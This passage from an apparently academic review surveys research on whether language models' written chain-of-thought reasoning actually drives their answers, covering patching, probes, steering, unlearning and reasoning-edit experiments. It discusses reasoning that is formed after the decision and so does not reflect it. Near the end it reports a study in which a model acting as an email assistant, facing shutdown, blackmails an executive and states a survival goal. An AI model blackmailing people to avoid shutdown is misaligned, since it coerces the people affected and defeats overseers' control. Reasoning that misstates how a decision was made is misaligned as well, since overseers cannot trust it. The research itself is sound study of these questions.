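Not all filler works this way. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so the filler could not have computed anything about the question. It still improved accuracy on multiplication problems without worked examples. They suggest that it may have helped by changing the tokens' positions or how attention was spread. Filler lists of animals or colours, by contrast, cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers. Accuracy alone is therefore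 not enough to show hidden computation, which requires something like the transplants.

Models can also produce the filler themselves. Given worked examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. When it did, its accuracy on systems of equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. Here the model samples r before y, as the factorisation describes, but a reader learns nothing from r about how the model reached y.

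This doesn't show that ordinary reasoning is mostly working space. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out the steps for the equations, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the steps, the values were spread across the dots and appeared in much the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately. This comparison covers only one task, but it suggests the model's computation follows the words more closely when they contain the steps.

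### Removing the states behind the reasoning

With real reasoning, the words and the hidden states both carry information, and researchers have to intervene on the states to separate the two. They usually do this with *activation patching*, in which they run the model twice, copy hidden states from one run into the other, and let the network continue from there. The filler transplants are an example of this method.

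Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used patching to take information away. They had a model process a question with its reasoning, then replaced the states at the reasoning positions, one layer at a time, with states from a run without reasoning. They recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. From these two falls, they computed an index for each layer:

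index = (fall from reasoning positions − fall from control positions) / (sum of the two falls)

If the fall is 0.6 at the reasoning positions and 0.2 at the control positions, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set the index to zero if it would be negative or if both falls are tiny.

On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, the average index over all layers was low for every model: 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two phi-4 models comes from training for reasoning. Grade-school math problems that needed more computation tended to have a higher index.

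They warn that a model can have a low index and still use its reasoning. Suppose the decision position gets all the information it uses from the reasoning in layer 5. Replacing the reasoning states in layer 20 then changes nothing, so layer 20 scores zero even though the reasoning determined the answer. Averaging over layers further obscures this dependence, because one high score among thirty low ones barely raises the mean.

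Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found a strong effect in the same Qwen3-4B. They gave the model lists of facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and asked it to follow a chain of two to six facts, stating each step. The entities were invented, so the model could not answer from stored knowledge. For each step, they prepared a second version of the list with one fact changed so that the step gave a different entity. They then took the hidden states from the place where the model stated the altered step and patched them into the original run without changing its text. The model then wrote the remaining steps and the answer.

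If the model uses the content of the step, its answer should change to one particular entity, which the researchers knew in advance. When they patched the step in layer 8, this happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched the same states into random positions. Patching the fact in the list instead of the step produced the predicted change in 83% of cases. By layer 20 of 36, patching the step no longer had any effect, so the relevant information had already moved to later positions. This pattern would give a zero in the upper layers of Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' index.

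It doesn't explain why their index was also zero in the lower layers. A likely reason is that the tasks differed. A model can answer many StrategyQA questions from stored knowledge, but it can't find the end of a six-step chain of invented names that way. The patches also differed. One study inserted states from a run with no reasoning, and the other inserted a specific alternative step. Neither study ran its test on the other's task, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

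Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then made the same change in the text by replacing the entity in the written step, and let the model continue. The answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. In 111 pairs it changed only with the edited text, and in 14 only with the patched states. The gap between the two tests was largest on the easiest chains, at about 20 points for two steps and 7 for six. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the answer changed as predicted in 67.6% of cases with edited text and 54.8% with patched states. The rate with patched states fell from 68.4% at two steps to 29.7% at six.

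They conclude that editing text overstates how far the answer depends on the stated step. They may be right, but editing the text removes the old step everywhere, while a patch in layer 8 leaves the old word in the text and the old states in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to them. These remnants may account for some of the missing 11 points. The edited text is also the relevant test for anyone who wants to know what correcting the written reasoning would do.

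### Inserting states from a reasoning run

Mehrafarin and colleagues moved information the other way, into a run without the reasoning. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B solve grade-school mathematics problems step by step and saved the hidden states. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the hidden state at the last position of the prompt with one of the saved states. Before any replacement, the model answered 8.7% of the problems correctly without reasoning and 84.6% with it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one replacement led to the correct answer, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong with reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was 99.7%.

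These figures count a problem as solved if any patch works, and thousands were tried on each problem. In a check on 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, an average of 650 per problem. When the researchers replaced the patched-in states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of these patches still produced the right answer. So the content of the states matters, but about a fifth of the successes needed only a disturbance.

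The patched model also often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction. When it wrote full reasoning, it was right in 62.5% of cases on average. When it gave only an answer, it was right in 10.8%, not far above the 8.7% without a patch. States from early in the original reasoning worked best. With enough room to write, one location in the first quarter of the reasoning was sufficient for up to 80% of the problems, while no single location in the later quarters reached more than 24%. These early states probably trigger step-by-step reasoning that then finds the answer in the usual way, since a state from so early in the text is unlikely to contain a finished solution.

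In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined the saved states into one direction per question. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had given the right answer (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻), and computed:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along d and let the model write. Across 25 tasks, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models scored higher than with full reasoning (69% and 77%) and wrote only 19 tokens on average.

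The researchers needed the correct answer to sort the states, so the direction they selected contained information about that answer. The results therefore don't show that the models already knew the answers. On a true-or-false question, a direction chosen because it produces "true" when "true" is correct may do little more than push the model towards "true". When the researchers averaged the directions over a task and used the same one for every question, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without rotation. A program trained to predict the direction from the question didn't improve accuracy either.

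Patching of this kind shows that inserting a state is enough to produce an answer, but not that the model normally uses that state. Removing a state from a normal run is a better test of normal use, though it can miss a state the model does use. If two positions hold the same information, removing only one of them changes nothing, so the model may seem to need neither.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, make a similar distinction between an answer that depends on a concept and one that researchers can merely steer with it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. They ran five models on each question with and without reasoning and compared the features at the position just before the answer. Then, in the run without reasoning, they removed the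 features that both runs shared and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

Removing the shared features lowered it much more than removing the same number of other features at random, which had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues also found an effect when they removed the shared features from the run with reasoning. The number of features the two runs shared barely predicted the size of the effect. Among questions with above-median overlap, about 54% showed an above-median fall, barely more than the 50% expected if overlap and effect size were unrelated.

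This is good evidence that the two runs use the same mechanisms just before the answer, but weaker evidence about whether the decision depends on the reasoning. Wang and colleagues included only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and some of the shared features may represent that answer. If a model settled on "B" from the question alone and then wrote reasoning that had no effect, both runs would contain features for "B", and removing them would make "B" less likely. The test score would be high even though the decision did not depend on r.

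### Making a model unlearn a step

Text edits and patches leave the knowledge stored in the parameters unchanged, so Tutek and colleagues (2025) proposed testing its role by changing the parameters themselves. They call the method faithfulness through unlearning reasoning steps. As Zaman and Srivastava describe it, the model first answers a question and writes its reasoning. The researchers pick one step, for example "Laptops were invented in the twentieth century", and train the model to be less likely to produce it, with a penalty that keeps the rest of its behaviour close to what it was. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without any reasoning.

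If w stands for the original parameters and w′ for those after unlearning, the step passes the test when the most probable answer changes:

answer(x; w) ≠ answer(x; w′)

The reasoning as a whole counts as faithful if at least one step passes the test. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, because otherwise the answer without reasoning would not be the decision that the reasoning is supposed to explain.

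A positive result shows that the parameters behind the step also support the answer. The model answered differently after losing its knowledge about laptops, so it had been using that knowledge to answer. But r is absent when the model answers, both before and after unlearning, so the influence that the test detects goes directly from the parameters to the decision. The same parameters separately produce the written step. They are a common cause of both, as in Model A, whose decision does not depend on what it writes. A step can therefore be an accurate report of knowledge that the model used and still have no effect on the decision.

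The result also depends on how cleanly the unlearning works. Training a model to forget one sentence about laptops may damage related knowledge about computers or dates, which could itself change the answer. Reasoning with ten steps also has ten chances to pass the test.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the test to reasoning that didn't mention a hint that had swayed the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable reasoning texts passed, on every dataset and with every kind of hint. They also replaced the whole reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. This removes both the words and most of the working space, so it can't show which one the answer needed. The models ranked differently on the two tests. gemma-3-4b-it changed its answer more often than the Llama models when it lost the written reasoning, but less often when it unlearned a step.

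## Decisions formed before the reasoning is complete

A decision can depend entirely on the written reasoning even if the model formed it before writing any of that reasoning. The factorisation p(r | x) p(y | x, r) makes it easy to confuse two questions. Whether the decision depends on the reasoning concerns the decision stage, while whether the reasoning produced the decision concerns the reasoning stage, because it is about why the model wrote this text and not another.

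### Choosing first and reading the choice back

Suppose a refund model settles on "decline" while it reads the customer's message, then writes reasoning that supports a refusal. At the decision stage, it bases its decision on that reasoning, so it would approve the refund if an experimenter substituted reasoning that favoured one. Full mediation holds because the input affects the decision only through the written reasoning. But the model wrote that reasoning because it had already settled on refusing, so the reasoning did not lead it to refuse.

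A second model might decline the same customer by applying the policy. It counts forty days, compares them with the thirty allowed, finds no exception and declines. Both models could write the same sentences with the same probabilities, and both would follow any complete reasoning that someone pasted in. They would differ if someone changed the reasoning partway through, say from "the policy allows thirty days" to "the policy allows sixty", and had them continue from there. The second model would approve, while the first would give some other ground, such as a missing receipt, and still decline.

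The first model shows *early commitment*, meaning that its decision is fixed, or nearly so, before the reasoning is complete. The hidden states at the input positions depend only on x, so they are the same in every run on that input. A model that declines a customer in 69% of runs therefore can't have fixed its decision before it writes the first token, although it may already lean towards refusal. It could still fix the decision in its opening sentence.

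### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers look for early decisions with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts something about a model's output from a hidden state. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning. They averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and questions that it went on to answer "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

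w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe scores a new question by how closely the question's hidden state points in the direction w. The AUC (area under the curve) measures the probe's quality as the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes-or-no tasks. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they checked how often the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

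| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

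The anachronism task comes close to the thought experiment. The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach it. Yet wrong reasoning changed the answer more than half the time in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "formed before the CoT [chain of thought] but held defeasibly". Real models can therefore commit to an answer early and still depend on the reasoning.

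They also point out that the probe did best where reasoning helped least, but the pattern is loose. Reasoning helped about as much with sports as with logic, yet the probe did much better on sports. Gemma 2 9B, which gained 24 points from reasoning on logic, also had the highest AUC on that task. A weak probe result also doesn't prove that the model has no early answer. For Qwen 2.5 3B on logic, the AUC was only 0.69, but removing the reasoning changed none of its 50 answers.

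Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how early two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. They used two test sets. Before the first reasoning token, their probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.9 in the fourth. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end.

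The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end matched over 80% of the time. So the final decision often matched an early leaning, but in a minority of cases it apparently changed during the reasoning.

### Steering the early answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the direction w affects the answer, researchers add a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model is running, a method called *activation steering*:

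h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes", a negative α pushes it towards "no", and a larger value pushes harder.

Cox and colleagues steered the models away from their correct answers. The abstract of another version of their paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this flipped over 50% of answers. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because a model disrupted enough to guess would also flip about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The comparison with random directions is better evidence. Steering along w flipped more answers than an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to it, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

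The steered models often wrote reasoning that matched the answer they were pushed towards. When the researchers steered one model towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning was correct but the model drew the opposite conclusion. A language model judged a random sample of 200 flipped answers and labelled 47 as false premises with a conclusion that followed, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that didn't, and 108 as having both faults. The last group suggests that strong steering often just damaged the reasoning.

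Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models towards or away from calling a tool and report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test set. At the strongest setting, the range was 11% to 79%. A steering direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

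Neither study changed only the early state. Cox and colleagues used a probe to read the answer at the last token of the prompt but steered every token after it, so they never altered the state they had probed. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the prompt, the reasoning and the response together. The results show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the decision, but not that the model had already decided by then.

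### Forcing an answer after each sentence

Another way to find out when a decision forms is to stop the reasoning after each sentence and make the model answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* did this with Qwen3 models of four sizes and with GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. Each run produced a sequence of forced answers, starting with one given before any reasoning. The table shows the range of results across the six settings.

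| Task | Forced answer never changed | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 |
| Numerical mathematics | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% appears to exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences. Counting every change raises the share to about 37%.

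The last change in the forced answer can be identified only after the reasoning ends, and some reasoning will follow it unless it falls in the final sentence. If a model checks its calculation and finds it correct, its forced answers stay the same, just as they would if it could no longer change its answer. The 760 tokens didn't change the forced answer in those runs, but they might have if the check had found an error.

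In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's confidence in its forced answer as well as the answer. They tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the probability of the model's top answer after sentence i.

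Confidence in the final answer usually rose abruptly. In 3,119 reasoning texts by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed high in every text Scalena and colleagues analysed. They call the remaining reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, even when the model appears to question or recheck its result.

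To test this, researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the reasoning, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. When they altered half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of cases, respectively.

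The comparison is slightly uneven because the second test left the text before the boundary intact, so the model could still rely on it. Even so, 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. "Epiphenomenal" is therefore too strong if it means the decision stage ignores the later reasoning. The later reasoning the model wrote did not change its answers, but different later reasoning sometimes would have. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later reasoning is useless, since they measured only its effect on forced answers.

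Their results also concern a different kind of early commitment from the one probes are used to detect. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and questions where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining cases, the reasoning up to the boundary helped to produce the answer, and the boundary may often be the sentence in which the model completed the calculation. Before the boundary, the model was often confident in one or more answers that it later dropped. Different runs on the same mathematics problem tended to go through the same provisional answers, so these seem to come largely from the problem rather than from chance in the sampling.

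### Whether a readable answer is already a decision

When a question is easy, a probe can predict the model's answer before the reasoning begins, even if the model hasn't decided yet. We can predict that a clerk working out 12 × 12 on paper will write 144, but the clerk still gets the answer from the calculation. Similarly, a probe that detects an iPhone in a sentence about the Second World War can predict that the model will find an anachronism, even if the model reaches that verdict by reasoning about the iPhone.

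The tool-calling tests are open to this objection. One of them mixes straightforward requests that suit the available tool with requests that no available tool can meet. The model has to work out whether the request matches the tool before it can decide, so a probe could do well by detecting the match or mismatch rather than a decision. Cox and colleagues similarly think that their own probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored message that the answer is A.

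One of their results is harder to explain this way. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.99. A probe that detected only the correct answer to each question would have scored much lower, so this one seems to have predicted the model's mistakes too. That assumes most of the mistakes were wrong answers rather than outputs in which the researchers' program could find no answer. But even a predictable mistake could come from a bias that distorts the reasoning, which then leads to the wrong answer.

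Information can also be readable without having much effect. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied models that reason in vectors instead of words. Information about the task was readable from those vectors, but steering along the corresponding directions hardly changed the text the models then wrote.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether a model will be right from finding when its preference becomes stable. A probe applied at one moment can't show stability, because the preference might change later.

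Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, describes what may be a case of a model deciding before its reasoning is complete. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, to read the state just before the model gave its recommendation. In five of six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle reported "walk".

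Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this. But the oracle read the state after nearly all of the reasoning, immediately before the model recommended driving. It may have detected a general association between short distances and walking rather than the model's decision. The evidence also depends on how the question is worded. With an open question about what the model would answer, the oracle identified only 2 of 16 recommendations to walk, even when it could read the states at the recommendation. When the question named both options, it identified 11.

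### Crossing steered reasoning with an unsteered decision

Steering throughout a run can change both the reasoning and the decision. It might change the decision directly and the reasoning alongside it, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the decision. Cox and colleagues argue against the second explanation because steered models sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that didn't follow. But they also steered the answer tokens, which could have caused the mismatch. They acknowledge this and leave the necessary experiment to future work.

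That experiment is a version of the mixed cases in mediation analysis. Let P(t, s) be the probability of the new decision, where t is 1 if the experimenter steers the decision stage and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if the reasoning comes from a steered run and 0 otherwise. The indirect effect through the written reasoning is P(0, 1) − P(0, 0).

Measuring the indirect effect requires the crossed test. The experimenter generates reasoning under steering, pastes the text into a fresh run, and lets the model decide without steering. The fresh run is necessary because turning the steering off partway through the original run would leave steered hidden states at the reasoning positions, where they could still affect the decision. As with the loan models, one can also measure the indirect effect from the other starting point, here P(1, 1) − P(1, 0), which is how *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026)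 defines it.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, looking at when it refuses requests. Steering both the reasoning and the decision stages reversed 94% of decisions. When the model read reasoning from steered runs but was not steered itself, 48% reversed. The text alone therefore carried about half of the effect, while the rest needed steering at the decision stage as well. This result covers only one model and one kind of decision.

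*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, using choices involving risk, such as whether to accept a gamble. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning shifted the choices much as steering everything did. The paper concludes that much of steering's influence runs through the reasoning. But the unsteered decision tokens could still attend to steered hidden states, so the result doesn't show whether that influence came from the reasoning text or the hidden states behind it.

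Esakkiraja and colleagues' results also hint that steering works partly through the reasoning text. Their strongest steering towards calling a tool flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one test set when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered without reasoning. If steering acted only on the decision, we would not expect reasoning to double its effect. But a run with reasoning has many more steered tokens, and their combined influence could explain the difference even if the text itself has little effect.

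Researchers can change the input instead of steering the model, as Zaman and Srivastava did when they pasted reasoning written under a hint below the question without the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) extends this design to parts of the reasoning. It uses 40 questions on which a hint had swayed the model, with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. It places longer and longer opening portions of that reasoning below the question without the hint and samples 100 continuations of each. This can show where in the reasoning the hint's influence builds up.

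Neither outcome of a crossed test would rule out early commitment. If the whole effect ran through the text, the model might still resemble the refund model, which settles on a refusal and then reads it back from the text. If none of the effect did, the decision would not depend on the written reasoning. The test also can't show whether the model wrote its reasoning to fit a verdict or reached the verdict by weighing the evidence in a biased way. Changing the reasoning partway would help distinguish these two cases, because a committed model should reach the same answer by different reasoning.

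### How the pattern varies

Forced answers almost never changed when models chose a tool, but they usually changed in numerical mathematics, which fits other evidence that models don't fix arithmetic answers early. The form of the answer accounts for some of this gap, because a blind guess among four options will match the final answer a quarter of the time, while a guessed number will rarely match. But at least half of the multiple-choice answers stayed the same throughout, well above what guessing would produce.

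Harder questions seem to reduce early commitment without removing it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found more changes of answer on three difficult benchmarks, but models still wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning tokens after the last change. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task. Gemma-4-26B typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They contrast this with Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning written after the model had reached its answer depended on difficulty. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions their models could answer without reasoning, and so removed many of the easiest ones.

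Training for reasoning may also affect how early a model commits to an answer. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe was much weaker except on anachronisms, where its AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly more answers than steering in a random direction, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models form more of their answers during the reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted and steered tool calls in two other reasoning models, so training for reasoning doesn't prevent early commitment when the decision is simple.

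## What happens to the decision when the reasoning is changed

Experiments that change a model's reasoning give conflicting results. In some, wrong reasoning makes most of the decisions wrong, while in others models still reach the right answer after researchers insert random characters or an encyclopedia paragraph into their reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers replaced and whether the model could continue reasoning afterwards.

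### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later studies have adapted. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 reasoning texts per question, most three to six sentences long. The researchers changed these texts and then asked the model for its answer.

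In the table, s₁ to sₙ are the sentences of the reasoning r.

| Test | What the model has before it answers | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | s₁ to sᵢ, with the rest cut off | Whether the later sentences affect the answer |
| Mistake | s₁ to sᵢ₋₁, a faulty version of sᵢ and a new ending | Whether an error carries through to the answer |
| Paraphrase | A reworded s₁ to sᵢ and a new ending | Whether the exact wording affects accuracy |
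| Filler | A row of dots | Whether extra token positions improve accuracy |

Truncation and filler test the decision stage alone. Truncation, for example, compares p(y | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) with p(y | x, r). The mistake and paraphrase tests also involve the reasoning stage, because the model writes a new ending e before it answers. With r′ as the altered beginning, the probability of a decision is:

Σₑ p(e | x, r′) p(y | x, r′, e)

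If the answer stays the same after a mistake is added to the reasoning, the decision stage may have ignored the reasoning. But the model may have corrected the mistake while reasoning and based its answer on the correction.

One question described a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers' faulty sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

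The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The two scores are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 1.0 |
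| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 2.7 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.8 |

The same model therefore depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. The accuracy gained from reasoning predicted this dependence poorly. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. The mistake scores may be somewhat too high, because resampling the ending can change the answer even without a mistake.

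Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning came neither from extra computation alone nor from information hidden in the phrasing. However, several recent models do better with filler, and the paraphrase result does not hold for the reasoning models described below.

The researchers also measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on addition, answers changed less often for larger models and easier sums. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But a more capable model is also more likely to reach the same answer without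 the reasoning, even if it relies on the reasoning when it is there.

### When the reasoning already states the answer

Reasoning often ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much this sentence explains the results of experiments that insert errors into the reasoning. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B grade-school math problems with complete worked solutions and asked for the answer. Garcia put errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping arithmetic operations and raising numbers by one.

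With intact solutions, the model was right 97% of the time. Errors in the first or middle third made no difference, but errors in the last third cut accuracy to 21%. Most of that drop came from corrupting the sentence that stated the answer. When Garcia removed that sentence and repeated the test, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76.

In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

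| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the steps. It does matter more, but the steps have a larger effect than the first two rows suggest. For Qwen 2.5-3B, correct steps add 5 points when the answer line is correct and 38 points when it is wrong. A correct answer line hides most of the effect of the steps because the model can get the same answer from either.

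Larger models were less likely to follow a wrong answer line after correct steps. In one format, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model followed it in 59% of cases, the 14-billion model in 6% and the 32-billion model in 1%. The rates depend on the presentation, since the 7-billion model followed the wrong line every time in another format. When Garcia put the wrong answer in a header above the question instead of at the end of the solution, the 7-billion model followed it in 2% of cases.

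The models did not settle on their answers early. Garcia let the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models write their own solutions and stopped them after each step to ask for the answer. After one step they were right on 2% of problems, compared with 56% and 49%, respectively, after a full solution. But when Garcia gave the smaller model its own finished solutions with a wrong last line, it followed that line in 69% of cases.

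These findings are compatible because the steps determine which answer the model writes, and the decision stage then mostly copies that answer. Editing the steps of a finished solution therefore misses their main effect, which is on the answer line. The refund model's sentence "So I will decline" raised the same problem.

Garcia presents the first experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' procedure, but Garcia's models received finished solutions and wrote no new steps. In the original 2023 mistake test, the model wrote a new ending after the mistake, so the error could also change the stated answer. The problem Garcia found is therefore most serious for experiments that edit finished reasoning. It can also affect truncation, since cutting off the last sentence usually removes the stated answer. Lanham and colleagues avoided a version of the problem in their paraphrase test by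 rewording only the beginning of the reasoning.

Removing the answer line can itself lower accuracy. When Garcia replaced it with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on otherwise intact solutions fell from 61% to 27%. Many of the model's correct answers seem to have depended on the answer line, which makes the effect of errors in the remaining steps hard to measure.

### Replacement text from the model and from elsewhere

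The effect of an edit may also depend on who wrote the new text. *Thought Branches* tested this with a model acting as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and sometimes blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning that might deter it from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

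The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at the chosen point. They compared the sentences' meanings numerically and kept those that expressed, for example, doubt. The model then continued from one of these.

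Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The results were similar for whistleblowing, in which the model reports the affair to other people.

Off-policy text often doesn't fit what comes before it, so the model may continue as if it weren't there. In one run, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" right after the model noted that only the executive could start the shutdown, and the model went on to discuss his keycard. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of off-policy sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11% of on-policy sentences.

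But this explains only part of the difference. The model changed its plan right after 62–65% of the off-policy sentences, close to the 67% for on-policy ones. It may often have returned to its original plan later, since the emails that prompted the plan were still in the input. The sentences may also have differed in content. In one example, the model's own sentence was "However, that's speculative", an objection to the particular plan it was considering. A handwritten "I'm not sure" also expresses doubt, but is vaguer.

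On-policy sentences aren't always more effective than handwritten ones. In mathematics, 32% of on-policy sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. *Thought Branches* suggests that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

Deleting a sentence can also have little effect because the model writes the same idea again later. The researchers resampled the reasoning repeatedly and counted how many attempts it took before the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

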